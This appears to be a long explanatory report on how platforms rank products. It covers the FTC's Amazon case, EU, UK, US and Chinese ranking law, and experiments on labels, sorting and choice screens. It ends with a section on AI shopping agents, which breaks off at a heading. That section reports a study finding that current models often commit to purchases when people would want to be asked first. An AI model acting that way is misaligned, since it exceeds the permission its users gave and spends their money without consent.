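In a hypothetical example, a seller charges $100 for a lamp on Amazon because of Amazon's fees, but could sell it for $90 on its own website. If it would lose most of its Amazon sales by charging less on its website, it will charge $100 on both. Someone who buys from the website then pays $10 more without seeing Amazon's ranking. A study that compares different orderings of products on Amazon's pages would not measure this loss.

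The FTC also alleges that Amazon favours its own products over products it knows are better, and that it has replaced relevant organic results with advertisements. The complaint alleges that Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, told executives to accept more irrelevant advertisements because they were so profitable. If the FTC proves he gave this instruction, it would be unusually direct evidence that a platform knowingly made its results worse for shoppers.

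Amazon denies breaking the law and says its practices have led to lower prices, a wider selection and faster delivery. When sellers charge less elsewhere, Amazon says it doesn't feature their offers because they aren't competitively priced and no shopkeeper wants to promote a bad deal. This rule might benefit shoppers who see only Amazon if sellers respond by cutting their Amazon prices, but it does harm if sellers instead raise their prices everywhere else. Which response is more common matters more to the FTC's case than how many clicks a demoted seller loses.

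In September 2024, the judge allowed the main federal claims to continue. In August 2026, the FTC and 22 states brought a separate case alleging that Amazon overcharged advertisers by more than $20 billion (Law360, *FTC, AGs Say Amazon Pocketed $20B With Fraudulent Auctions*). That case is about the price of advertisements rather than how Amazon orders its results.

A judge will hear the original case without a jury. Law360's *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials* reports that in the autumn of 2026 the two sides disagreed about whether to keep the planned late-March start, because a related California trial looked likely to be delayed. By the end of November, the original case was still due to begin on 29 March 2027, according to Rhodes (2026) in *Price Fixing*.

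## What does the law require of a platform that ranks?

The law usually lets a platform order hotels however it likes, provided it doesn't mislead people about the order. The cases against Trivago and the British hotel sites were therefore about what the sites told travellers. EU law also makes platforms explain how they rank, requires the largest ones to offer an order that ignores users' personal profiles, and stops a few very large companies from favouring their own services. None of these rules requires a platform to put the best option for the buyer first.

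### What a platform has to disclose

The strictest disclosure rule concerns payment. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, a 2005 law that covers almost anything a business does to sell to consumers, has a blacklist of practices that are illegal whatever their effect. In 2019, the EU added to this list the practice of showing search results without clearly disclosing which results are advertisements and which sellers paid specifically to rank higher. A regulator that finds a hidden payment therefore doesn't have to prove that it led anyone to make a worse choice.

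A higher commission can count as payment for ranking. The 2019 amendment's introductory text gives the example of an increased commission per sale that specifically leads to a higher place. Ordinary listing fees generally don't count, because they buy other services. So a hotel that raises its commission from 15% to 20% in return for a higher place has paid for it, but one that pays the same 15% as everyone else hasn't, even if the site earns more from it because its rooms are expensive.

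Platforms must also explain the main criteria behind their rankings. Four EU laws contain a version of this duty, and they overlap a good deal.

| EU law | Who has to explain | Where the explanation goes |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | Sites where people can search offers from different sellers | A section that people can easily reach from the results |
| Consumer Rights Directive | Marketplaces where people can buy from other sellers | A section that people can easily reach from the offers, before they buy |
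| Digital Services Act, Article 27 | Online platforms, except small companies | Terms and conditions |
| Platform-to-Business Regulation | Marketplaces and search engines | Terms for the businesses they list; a public description for search engines |

A hotel site might explain that it considers past bookings, price and commission, and say which counts most. It doesn't have to publish its formula or explain why a particular hotel came sixth. A traveller can therefore learn that commission affects the order, but not whether the top hotel would have been second or fortieth without commission.

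The two consumer directives cover search results but not rows such as "Trending destinations", which appear without a search. Article 27 of the Digital Services Act covers both, because it applies to any automated system that a platform uses to suggest or prioritise information. It also requires a platform that offers several ways of ordering information to let people switch between them easily. But the Act defines an "online platform" as a service that publishes material supplied by its users, such as hotels' listings or people's videos, so a streaming service that shows only films it has made or licensed is generally not covered.

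The Platform-to-Business Regulation mainly protects sellers. A marketplace has to tell the hotels it lists whether they can pay to rank higher and how paying would affect their ranking. It also has to describe any ways it treats its own products differently. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed repealing the regulation as part of a package to simplify digital law, arguing that newer laws largely cover the same issues.

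The rules cover search engines less completely. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive exempts them from explaining their main ranking criteria because the Platform-to-Business Regulation already requires it, and Article 27 of the Digital Services Act is addressed to online platforms. Other parts of the newer laws may fill the gap for Google, but a smaller search engine could end up with no equivalent duty.

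The UK had left the EU by the time the 2019 changes took effect. Its Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 covers hidden payment through general bans on misleading statements and on leaving out information people need to make an informed choice. A site that sells places in a list it calls "recommended" could break both. Since April 2025, the CMA has been able to decide that a company broke these rules and fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover without going to court, as it previously had to.

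### An order that ignores the user's profile

Article 38 of the Digital Services Act requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, including Booking.com, to offer an alternative to personalised ranking. Each of their recommender systems must have at least one option that isn't based on profiling, the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone.

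The option to switch off profiling under Article 38 could help a traveller who suspects that a site lists more expensive hotels first because of their past luxury bookings. With profiling off, the site can still use the city, dates and number of guests to rank hotels, since those are part of the search, and it can still use the commission it earns. The profiled order can also remain the default.

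The same companies must assess each year whether their services, including their recommender systems, create serious risks to consumer protection and other rights, and must take reasonable steps to reduce those risks. This duty could in principle apply to a harmful ranking even if the platform has fully explained it. But it concerns society-wide risks, so it would be poorly suited to a dispute about which of two hotels should come first.

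### Fair treatment of rivals

Article 6(5) of the Digital Markets Act bans gatekeepers, very large companies that the Commission has designated, from ranking their own products or services above similar ones from others. The Act defines ranking as relative prominence, so a gatekeeper can break the rule by giving its own service a bigger box or a map, just as it can by giving it a higher position. The gatekeeper must also rank on "transparent, fair and non-discriminatory" terms. The Commission's July 2026 decision against Google is the main guide so far to how strictly it interprets these words.

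In May 2024, the Commission also designated Booking.com's owner as a gatekeeper. The ban on self-preferencing matters less for a site that lists only other companies' hotels. A hotel might still argue that a paid boost makes the ranking unfair. The company would reply that it offers every hotel the same boost on the same terms, and it is unclear who would win.

The UK writes its rules for one company at a time. In October 2025, the CMA found that Google had "strategic market status" in general search, so the 2024 Act allows the CMA to impose specific conduct requirements on Google. In January 2026, it proposed one on fair ranking. Google would have to show the CMA and its own users that it ranks results fairly, including in its AI-generated answers, and give businesses an explanation of its approach and an effective way to complain. Such a requirement binds Google only once the CMA has consulted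 on it and imposed it.

The EU and the UK differ in how they treat benefits to users. The Commission ruled against Google without showing that users were harmed. Under the UK Act, a company can defend conduct that breaks a requirement by showing that the benefits to users outweigh the harm to competition and couldn't be achieved another way. Google's argument that a map is more useful than a list of links for a hotel search could therefore matter more in the UK than in the EU.

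### Manipulative design and the carve-out

Article 25 of the Digital Services Act seems the obvious rule to apply to a ranking that exploits people. It prohibits online platforms from designing, organising or operating their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users, or otherwise materially distorts their ability to make free and informed decisions. A ranking is part of how a platform organises its interface.

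The second paragraph of the article narrows the ban considerably by excluding practices that the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive or EU data protection law already covers. Lawyers disagree about what "covers" means. If it means everything within the directive's scope, Article 25 barely applies to hotel bookings, because the directive deals with practically every way of selling to consumers. If it means only what the directive actually bans, Article 25 could prohibit manipulative designs that the directive allows.

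On the wider reading, a regulator has to rely on the directive's general clause and show that a practice falls short of professional diligence and is likely to materially distort the average consumer's economic behaviour. The directive defines such distortion as appreciably impairing someone's ability to make an informed decision, leading them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made. Experiments on position effects are good evidence that people decide differently, but weaker evidence that they were less able to make an informed decision, since someone who scrolls past three hotels and books the fourth has seen accurate prices for all of them.

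### The Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026, the Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act to update these consumer rules. It will not become law until the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, agree on a text, and they may change it.

The proposal would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive with a regulation, a type of EU law that applies directly in every member state. The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that the regulation would keep the substance of the directive, including the rules on misleading omissions and the existing blacklist. The proposal affects ranking most clearly by keeping the ban on hidden payment for a higher place, which the Commission could help to enforce.

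Article 10 would add a general ban on manipulative design. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) sets out its wording, which covers interfaces "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or otherwise likely to materially distort their economic behaviour. The ban closely follows Article 25 of the Digital Services Act but would apply to every trader with an online interface, including those that aren't online platforms, such as a hotel chain that sells only its own rooms.

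The Article 10 ban doesn't single out ranking, but its wording is broad enough to cover rankings that deceive people. It is much less clear when an honest ranking would "manipulate" them. Every list, even an alphabetical one, has a position effect, so a regulator would need to show more than that travellers favour the options at the top.

The proposal's Annex I would also blacklist digital designs that are unfair in all circumstances. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) counts ten, including fake notifications, repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision, and deliberately complicated ways to refuse. *Digital Fairness Act* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds false low-stock claims, pre-ticked extras and nagging pop-ups. None of these examples from either paper is about the order of options.

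The Commission could add to the digital blacklist through a delegated act, a measure that it writes itself and Parliament or the Council can block. At present, only a new law can change the list. EU treaties don't allow the Commission to alter a law's essential elements this way, and the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog predicts disputes about whether a new outright ban would alter them.

Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome this power but want it to cover the whole blacklist, not only the digital part. The limit matters for ranking because the ban on hidden paid placement is in the older part of the list. As proposed, the Commission could probably ban a new ranking trick as a deceptive design, but it couldn't revise the ban on hidden paid placement without new legislation.

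Two other articles would cover practices related to ranking, but not ranking itself. Article 13 would ban some harmful uses of personalised pricing when a trader knows with reasonable certainty that the consumer is a minor or vulnerable. Price steering would fall outside this ban because it personalises the order of options, not their prices. Article 17 would require a way to turn off features that encourage compulsive use, such as autoplay and uninterrupted scrolling. This could change how many videos a feed shows someone, but not their order.

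### Who would enforce it, and who wants it

The change from a directive to a regulation is mostly about enforcement. The Commission can only enforce rules that apply directly, and a companion proposal would let it investigate serious infringements that spread across much of the EU and fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. National authorities in cross-border cases would keep their existing powers, under which the maximum fine must be at least 4% of turnover in the countries concerned. For a travel company with sales of €20 billion worldwide and €2 billion in the affected countries, the Commission could impose a fine of up to €1.2 billion, while the maximum under national powers could be as low as €80 million.

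The rules would apply 12 months after the law enters into force, which is a short time to redesign so many websites, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog. Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues (2026) write in *Digitalregeln*, a German collection of expert comments, that the whole law is due to be binding by 2030 at the latest.

The proposal may also make it unclear which law applies. Busch and colleagues note that the Digital Services Act would take precedence over the Digital Fairness Act where the two overlap. But the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive takes precedence over Article 25 of the Digital Services Act, and the proposal would turn references to that directive into references to the new Act. Read literally, these rules could give each law precedence over the other on the same hotel page. Domínguez de Olazábal, who works for the digital rights group EDRi, supports the ban but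 wants the relationship between the laws clarified.

Supporters argue mainly that existing law hasn't worked. Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026) consider the Digital Services Act too narrow in scope and too weakly enforced to prevent harmful design. *EU's plan to tackle manipulative digital practices will benefit consumers*, a statement from the European consumer organisation BEUC, cites a 2022 study that found at least one dark pattern on 97% of the most popular websites and apps in the EU. That figure doesn't measure how much harm these patterns cause. The Commission's impact assessment estimates that the proposed measures could prevent €13.7 billion of harm a year, including lost time, but this covers the whole proposal, so it can't be used as an estimate of harm from ranking.

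Busch, a law professor, thinks the new rules fit well with existing law and close real gaps. Industry groups disagree. *Digital Fairness Act Overlaps With Existing EU Rules* (Peters, 2026) sets out the technology association CCIA's objection that the proposal duplicates other laws just after the Commission promised to cut red tape. Svenskt Näringsliv's *Digital Fairness Act Risks Adding Unnecessary Red Tape* makes a similar complaint on behalf of Swedish employers. Three European retail associations, quoted in EUbusiness' *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), want lawmakers to focus on enforcement and real gaps.

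The retailers' argument is reasonable for paid ranking, because hiding payment for ranking is already illegal throughout the EU and the new Act would mainly add a stronger enforcer. The argument is weaker for manipulative design, because the carve-out leaves real doubt about what the law bans.

### The United States and China

No general US federal law requires a platform to explain its ranking. The FTC relies on a ban on unfair or deceptive practices, and its staff have told search engines since 2002 to distinguish paid results from others. In 2020, the student-loan comparison site LendEDU settled FTC charges that it had called its rankings objective while selling places in them. To challenge an honestly described order as unfair, the FTC would have to prove that it caused substantial harm, that consumers couldn't reasonably avoid the harm, and that benefits didn't outweigh it. A traveller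 who can sort by price with one click can avoid much of that harm. Competition law can apply to self-preferencing by a monopolist, but the American Innovation and Choice Online Act, a bill to ban it on the largest platforms, never became law.

China regulates the order itself a little more directly. Its E-Commerce Law, in force since 2019, requires platforms to offer several ways of sorting products, such as by price or sales, and to label results as advertisements when sellers bid for their place. A platform that tailors results to someone's interests or habits must also offer results that don't depend on personal characteristics. These rules give shoppers alternatives, but they too leave the platform free to choose its default order.

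### One hotel site, three orders

A hypothetical hotel site shows how the rules work together. The site is large, lists only other companies' hotels and calls its default order "Recommended". It could put its interests ahead of travellers' in these ways:

| Order | Hotel the site could list first | Hotel it lists first instead |
|---|---|---|
| Undisclosed commission | A: €100, 15% commission, 4% chance of a booking; earns the site 60 cents on average | B: €100, 20% commission in return for a boost, 3.5% chance; earns 70 cents |
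| Disclosed commission | A, as above | B, with a clear notice that it paid more to rank higher |
| Predicted revenue without payment | A, as above | C: €150, the usual 15% commission, 3% chance; earns 67.5 cents |

The undisclosed commission is the easy case. Hotel B agreed to pay more for a higher place, so the site breaks the EU blacklist by hiding the payment. If commission is one of the main ranking criteria, leaving it out of the explanation of the ranking also breaks the disclosure rules. British and American regulators would have to argue that the site misled people, and the label "Recommended" would support that argument.

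If a booking site clearly discloses the commission it earns from a hotel, it can generally leave that hotel where it is in the ranking. Travellers who ignore the notice may book the hotel just as often as before, but the law treats them as informed.

Ranking by predicted revenue is the hardest case. The site has moved Hotel C to the top to earn more, even though it is more expensive and less popular. Hotel C pays only the standard commission, so the ban on hidden payment doesn't apply, but the site still has to explain its main criteria. It might write that the order depends on "price and popularity", which is literally true, but most readers would assume that a lower price helps a hotel. A court could well find this misleading. If the site explains that it ranks hotels higher when it expects to earn more from them, it has probably done what the disclosure rules require.

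| Law | Undisclosed commission | Disclosed commission | Predicted revenue, honestly explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU ban on hidden paid results | Illegal | Legal | Doesn't apply |
| EU duties to explain main criteria | Illegal if commission is a main criterion | Legal if the site also explains its criteria | Legal |
| Digital Services Act, Article 38 | Site must offer an order without profiling, which can still use commission | Same | Site must offer an order without profiling, which can still use predicted revenue |
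| Digital Services Act, Article 25 | Consumer law probably applies instead | Same | Same |
| Digital Markets Act, Article 6(5), if the site is a gatekeeper | Probably illegal, because the terms aren't transparent | Unclear whether the boost is "fair" | No self-preferencing; fairness unclear |
| UK consumer law | Probably illegal | Generally legal | Generally legal |
| US federal consumer law | Illegal if the site misleads people | Generally legal | Generally legal |
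| Digital Fairness Act, if adopted as proposed | Illegal | Legal unless the design manipulates people | Legal unless the design manipulates people |

The CMA's proposed fair-ranking requirement concerns only Google, so it wouldn't apply to any of these orders. But it could affect whether travellers find the hotel site.

Almost no specific rule therefore stops the site from ranking hotels by revenue if it explains this honestly, and a regulator would have to rely on general standards of fairness. This gap may not be serious, because travellers in Greminger's simulations were still better off with a revenue order than with a random one. If the site were a gatekeeper and owned Hotel C, however, Article 6(5) would ban it from favouring C over similar hotels, even if it told every traveller it was doing so.

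## Do labels, sorting tools and choice screens help consumers?

The law mostly lets platforms choose how to order options, so buyers often have to protect themselves by using labels on paid results or sorting the list another way. A label can protect people only if they notice it, understand it and then choose better. Experiments have tested whether people notice and understand labels much more often than whether they choose better.

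### Labels on paid results

The Dutch consumer and competition authority, ACM, commissioned Leiden University to test labels on a copy of a popular platform. ACM's *Effective online information* reports that, after a simulated purchase, only 9% of participants remembered seeing the usual "sponsored" label, and 31% could explain what it meant.

In a second experiment, the researchers randomly showed people either "sponsored" or one of four versions of a label reading "paid position". The new wording raised the share who could explain the label from 32% to 50–55%. The wording alone did little to make people notice the label. Up to 31% remembered "paid position" when it appeared in a bright colour, but the share was only slightly higher for the grey version than for "sponsored". The share who said they had taken the label into account rose from 14% to 31–35%.

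The Danish Competition and Consumer Authority got a similar result by making a label clearer and more prominent. The share of people who knew that some results were paid nearly tripled, to 67%.

These experiments don't show that people chose better. Someone who takes a label into account may skip a sponsored hotel that was the best one on the page. Answers about a simulated purchase are also weak evidence of what people do with their own money. When a real platform in the Netherlands added a label to its sponsored results, ACM found that purchases barely changed. Users may have missed or misunderstood the label, in which case a clearer one might help. Or they may have found the sponsored results as relevant as the others, which would mean there was little harm to prevent.

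The wording of ad labels can change how often people click on ads on a real search engine. Edelman and Gilchrist (2012), in *Advertising Disclosures*, replaced the usual labels with "Paid Advertisements" for a random subset of users. Those users clicked on 25% fewer ads than people who saw "Sponsored links" and 27% fewer than people who saw "Ads".

The largest of these experiments measured more than clicks. Sahni and Nair (2016), in *Native Advertising, Sponsorship Disclosure and Consumer Deception*, randomly varied advertisements for 622 restaurants in the Zomato restaurant-guide app, which 265,975 people used during the test. Some users saw no advertisements. Others saw them without a label, with an ordinary "Ad" or "Sponsored" label, or with a label and a bold yellow highlight. If ordinary labels deceive people, the highlight should change which restaurants they call.

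In Sahni and Nair's experiment with restaurant advertisements, making the label more prominent made no detectable difference to calls, and neither did the choice between "Ad" and "Sponsored". The advertisements raised calls to the restaurants by 67%, but almost all the extra calls came from people who saw an advertisement, kept searching and later opened the restaurant's organic listing. Restaurants received more calls when their advertisements had an ordinary label than when they had none. Sahni and Nair conclude that people weren't being tricked into clicking and that they valued knowing who had advertised.

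This is good evidence about Zomato, where the advertisements were for restaurants that matched the search, but Sahni and Nair warn against applying it to irrelevant or badly labelled advertisements. The evidence also suggests why a fall in clicks is hard to interpret. A user who avoids a paid link may reach the same seller through an ordinary one, which leaves them no better or worse off.

The European Commission's *Behavioural study on transparency in online platforms* (2018) is more favourable to transparency, but its conclusion is broader than its experiment supports. It reports that people were 115% more likely to choose a product when they knew that the ranking was based on a criterion such as popularity, and concludes that transparency is clearly in consumers' interest.

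Veltri, Lupiáñez-Villanueva and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of online platform transparency of information on consumers’ choices*, describe the design. In four countries, 1,600 people made ten hypothetical choices between two restaurants shown in mock search results. The results gave no reason for their order, or said that it was alphabetical or based on popularity. The restaurant was either first or third in the list. The 115% is a rise in the odds, so the change in probability is much smaller. This table assumes that a restaurant would otherwise win half of the choices:

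| Change to the restaurant's listing | Change in odds | Chance of being chosen |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 50% |
| Page says the order is based on popularity | +115% | 68% |
| Restaurant is first rather than third | +47% | 60% |
| Page says the order is alphabetical | −9% | 48% |

A note about popularity works like a recommendation, so it would also help a mediocre restaurant. The note about alphabetical order was just as transparent, but it slightly reduced the restaurant's chances. People therefore responded to what they learned about the restaurant from the note, not to transparency itself. The experiment didn't test telling people that restaurants had paid for their positions, where disclosure is most likely to protect consumers.

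Labels cost little to add and give people information that many say they want. Their main drawback for buyers is that some will avoid a good option because its seller paid to show it to them.

### Sorting the list another way

A sorting tool can do more than a label because it lets people replace the platform's order with their own, but many don't use it. The CMA's 2017 study of price comparison sites used a survey by the research firm Kantar Public (2017). Among people who had used such a site in the past three months, 46% said they had re-ordered or filtered the results and 41% said they had done neither. The share who re-ordered the results may be much lower than 46%, because that figure includes people who only filtered, which leaves the remaining results in the site's order.

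The survey was a good one of its kind, with 4,083 respondents from a random sample of addresses, but it relied on respondents' memory. In a separate question, 27% of recent users didn't know whether they could re-order or filter. The question may have prompted others to assume that they could.

A low rate of sorting isn't always a problem. According to data from the sites, people seldom re-ordered lists that already put the lowest price first, presumably because many wanted that order. Misunderstanding the order is more worrying, because someone who wrongly thinks a list is sorted by price has no reason to look for the sort button. In interviews for the CMA, some users assumed that the cheapest deals came first, while others thought the order was random or reflected what was best for them.

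Sorting by price doesn't guarantee a good choice. In an experiment completed for the European Commission in 2014, people who saw rooms ranked by price picked the best deal only 39% of the time. Outside an experiment, people may also prefer a more expensive room. Ghose, Ipeirotis and Li found that people who could adjust a personalised ranking bought less, which is another reason not to assume that more control helps.

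There seem to be no good public figures on how many people use the rankings without profiling that EU law requires the largest platforms to offer. The comparison-site survey suggests that many people won't use them if they have to find a setting first.

### Choice screens

A choice screen makes people pick from a list instead of accepting a default, so it reaches those who would never open a settings menu. Google introduced choice screens on Android phones in Europe after the European Commission fined the company in 2018 for bundling its search app and browser with Android.

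Google changed the design of its choice screen several times. From April 2019, people who opened Google's app store after an update saw five search apps and five browsers, and could install as many as they liked alongside those already on the phone. Later, people setting up a new phone had to choose a search engine. At first, rivals had to bid every quarter for places on that screen in each country. After they complained, Google made the places free and listed the five engines with the largest market shares.

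Decarolis, Li and Paternollo (2025), in *Competition and Defaults in Online Search*, estimate that the European changes cut Google's market share by less than one percentage point, while similar interventions in Russia and Turkey cut it by more than ten. One reason for the difference is how many users each intervention reached, since a choice screen that appears only on new phones doesn't reach people who keep their old ones.

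The browser screens required by the Digital Markets Act show the same pattern. In *The Effect of Choice Screens on Mobile Browser Usage*, Akesson, Amlani and colleagues (2026) compared changes in Firefox use where the rule applied with changes elsewhere. From 15 months after the rule took effect, Firefox use was 113% higher on iPhones than it would have been without the screens, but only 12% higher on Android. Akesson and colleagues point out that the screen also appeared on existing iPhones, while on Android it appeared mainly on new devices.

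A rise of 113% can still be small in absolute terms. If 1% of iPhone users had used Firefox, that rise would take the share to 2.1%. Some of the study's authors work for Mozilla, which makes Firefox. Mozilla's *Six Million Selections Later* counts six million choices of Firefox on these screens, but choosing a browser during set-up doesn't show that someone kept using it or liked it more.

### Why people stay with Google

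A field experiment on web search helps to explain why making people choose often changes so little. Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, recruited 2,354 American desktop users from an online survey panel and analysed the 1,461 who stayed to the end. A browser extension recorded their searches for two months after the first survey. The researchers randomly divided the Google users into groups, including these:

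| What the researchers did | What happened |
|---|---|
| Asked people to choose a default search engine and showed them how to set it | 1.2% switched to Bing |
| Offered $10 to use Bing for two weeks, then asked people to choose | 58% switched, and 33% of those kept Bing |
| Offered $10 to use Bing for two days, then left them alone | 81% accepted, and 46% of those who switched still used Bing after two months |

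The active-choice group had only 149 people, so the true share choosing Bing could be a few percent. Even that would be far below the 33% who kept Bing after using it for two weeks, though both groups had the same free choice. Of those who kept it, 66% said it was better than they had expected. A choice screen can't correct people's mistaken beliefs about a search engine they have never used.

The last row of the table reflects inertia as well as learning. Among people who kept Bing without being asked to choose again, 38% said they preferred it, but 42% said they had forgotten to change back or couldn't be bothered.

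Allcott and colleagues then used these results in a market model to compare remedies. The model covers only Google and Bing on desktop computers.

| Simulated remedy | Change in Bing's share | Change in consumer welfare per person per year |
|---|---|---|
| Choice screen when people install Google's Chrome browser | +1.3 points | Small gain |
| Bing as the default on every browser | +39 points | −$73 |
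| Bing as the default, with a choice screen some time later | +15 points | About zero |
| No switching costs, inattention or mistaken beliefs | +13 points | +$6 |

The $73 loss arises because many people who strongly prefer Google would still end up using Bing through inattention, so the remedy would make competition look healthier while leaving users worse off. The delayed screen avoids most of that loss because people try Bing and then get an easy way back to Google. However, it still makes satisfied Google users spend some time with a search engine they like less. The model leaves out any later benefits from stronger competition.

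The participants were younger and better educated than American adults in general, and switching may be harder on a phone. But the finding agrees with the small effect that Google's choice screens had on real phone users in Europe.

### The order of a choice screen

A choice screen is a list, so it has its own position effect. The order of the browsers was one of the main things Mozilla (2023) tested in its choice-screen experiment, along with the number of browsers and the information given about them.

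Shuffling the order for each user is fairer to the companies because it shares the advantage of the top place equally, but it doesn't stop people from tapping whatever comes first. Suppose 100 people see five browsers, and 80 know which one they want while the other 20 tap the top one. If browser A is always on top, it gets all 20. If the order is random, each browser gets about four of them.

However, the 20 people may be worse off with the random order. If A would suit 12 of them best, the fixed order gives those 12 their best browser. The random order gives each person a one-in-five chance of getting their best browser, so only about four do. Random ordering is a sensible way to keep a dominant company from favouring itself, but it discards any useful information in the ranking. It also doesn't help a browser that people don't recognise or one that isn't on the list.

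Which options appear on a choice screen can matter as much as their order. The economist Michael Ostrovsky studied Google's auctions for places on its Android choice screen, in which search engines bid an amount per installation. In a hypothetical example, engine A earns €10 from each user who installs it, and 10% of people who see it do so. Engine B earns €20 per user, but only 4% install it. A place on the screen is worth €1.00 per viewer to A and €0.80 to B, so A would win an auction where engines pay per appearance. If engines pay per installation instead, B can bid up to €20 and A only €10, so B wins even though fewer people want it. Ostrovsky found that the 2020 auctions fitted this theory, and that paying per installation also gives engines a reason to extract more revenue from each user.

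A user's choice of search engine also has to apply wherever they search. In February 2026, the British consumer group Which? (2026) supported a CMA plan to make the chosen engine the default in the browser's address bar, the search app and the search widget. It warned that Google's widget might still be allowed to return Google results to someone who had chosen another engine.

### How an auditor could test a ranking

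A regulator could instead require a platform to change the order of options, for example by ignoring commission. This would also affect people who never read a label or use a menu. But Dinerstein and colleagues showed with eBay's search that a ranking rule that works for one kind of product can fail for another. A regulator therefore needs a way to check both the old order and its replacement.

To test whether a hotel site steers owners of expensive phones towards expensive rooms, an auditor could create pairs of test accounts that differ only in the phone they appear to use, run the same searches at the same moment and compare the average price of the first ten hotels. The auditor would also need pairs with identical phones, because a site's A/B tests can make results differ for reasons unrelated to the user. The European Commission used human mystery shoppers in a similar way in its 2018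 study of personalisation. Auditors can use test accounts without the platform's help, but the accounts have no real purchase history and don't buy anything, so they show only what a site displays.

The platform's own records cover real customers. If they include each hotel's score and commission, an auditor can recalculate past rankings with commission set to zero and see which hotels move. If the records are complete, this is strong evidence of what the algorithm does, but the auditor can't tell from it what people would have bought from the recalculated list.

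Access to such records has drawbacks. Google (2021) told the CMA that disclosing the precise signals behind a ranking lets bad actors manipulate it, and that disclosing data on individual users could reveal the algorithm and weaken the incentive to innovate. These are good arguments against publishing a formula, but much weaker ones against showing it to an auditor who must keep it confidential.

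To learn what people would have bought if commission had not affected the ranking, an auditor needs an A/B test that shows a small random share of visitors the options ranked without regard to commission. Habibi and colleagues note that platforms often limit a new feature to a few percent of traffic in case it does badly.

The test should compare groups of visitors rather than groups of hotels, because hotels in one list compete with each other. Suppose two hotels get 10 bookings each, and moving one above the other gives it 12 and leaves the other with 8. Comparing the hotels suggests a gain of 4 bookings, although the total is still 20.

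Outsiders can run some experiments without the platform's cooperation. Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, built a browser extension that randomly rearranges search results in the background. They swapped Google's first result with the second or third and recorded clicks to measure a search engine's power to redirect its users. An auditor would need other evidence to show that a company uses that power. The UK government has also tested rankings in a simulated shop with 432 headphones, using a random order as the baseline. A simulation gives researchers full control over the list, but it can't show how real shops rank products.

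### How many visitors does a test need?

Small experiments can easily fail to detect real harm. Allcott and colleagues also used their extension to reverse the order of Bing's organic results for some users. Those users rated the results as less relevant. Bing's market share fell by an estimated 3.4 percentage points, but the margin of error ranges from a fall of about nine points to a rise of two. The experiment therefore can't show whether a much worse order drives people away.

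An auditor can work out the necessary size in advance. Let p₁ be the share of visitors who buy with one order and p₂ the share with the other. A common standard is a test that raises a false alarm 5% of the time when the orders are equally good, and detects a real difference of the chosen size 80% of the time. The number of visitors needed in each group is then roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

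The term in square brackets measures how much purchases vary by chance, and 7.85 comes from the two error rates. If 4% of visitors buy with one order and 3% with the other, that term is 0.0675. Dividing by 0.01² and multiplying by 7.85 gives about 5,300 visitors per group.

| Share who buy | Difference | Visitors needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 4% or 3% | 1 percentage point | 5,300 |
| 50% or 49% | 1 percentage point | 39,200 |
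| 4% or 3.9% | 0.1 percentage points | 596,000 |

A fall from 4% to 3% would cut a site's sales by a quarter, so few platforms would choose such an order. A fall of a tenth of a point is more realistic, but detecting it takes over a hundred times as many visitors because the formula divides by the square of the difference. A site with a million visitors a day could still detect it in a month by putting 2% of them in each group, but an outside researcher with a few thousand volunteers could not.

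Counting purchases would also miss price steering, which can move people to more expensive rooms without changing the number of bookings. An auditor should compare the prices people pay, their cancellations and their later ratings as well.

A test disadvantages the visitors who get the worse order. If the auditor's alternative lowers purchases from 4% to 3%, a test that shows it to 5,300 people loses about 53 purchases. A completely random order could do more damage, as Airbnb's losses from shuffling suggest. An auditor can limit the loss by removing only the suspected influence, such as commission, from the ranking.

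## What changes when an AI assistant selects the options?

An auditor of a hotel ranking can start from a list, but a traveller who asks a chatbot for a hotel in Paris may get three suggestions, or only one, and never see the hundreds of others. If the chatbot is part of an AI agent, software that carries out tasks for its user, it may also book the room. The order of hotels on a travel site may then affect which ones the agent selects, and that selection may in turn affect the traveller's choice.

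### Assistants that shop

OpenAI launched an agent, Dots, for paying ChatGPT users in September 2026. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week, and many of them use it to compare products and decide what to buy. In November, OpenAI released the wallet to American Pro subscribers, which lets their agents also pay. OpenAI has since extended Dots to the cheaper Plus plan and to the European Economic Area, according to Prayoga's *OpenAI Perluas Akses Agen AI Dots ke Pengguna ChatGPT Plus* (2026).

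For now, people have to approve each purchase. Steele (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*, explains that users review the items and the total, then confirm with a fingerprint or face scan, and that OpenAI wants agents to have more control later. This step is useful because *Preference Is Not Permission* (2026) found that current models often commit to purchases when people would want the agent to ask first. But if the approval screen shows only the agent's choice, users are more likely to notice a wrong colour or an unexpected fee than to find out about a better hotel the agent never mentioned.

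Dots comes with a subscription, while Meta's agent, Muse, is free. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has said the company plans to fund Muse by taking a cut of transactions (*OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day*, 2026). Advertising is another possible source of revenue. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro note in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) that major companies are already testing sponsored content in chatbots, although chat advertising had earlier been called a "last resort".

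A company that takes a cut of the transactions its AI assistant arranges has the same incentives as a booking site to favour expensive rooms and sellers that pay more commission. Charging a subscription weakens these incentives, because a dissatisfied customer can cancel. The incentives alone don't show that Muse or Dots steers users.

### Does a shop's order sway the agent?

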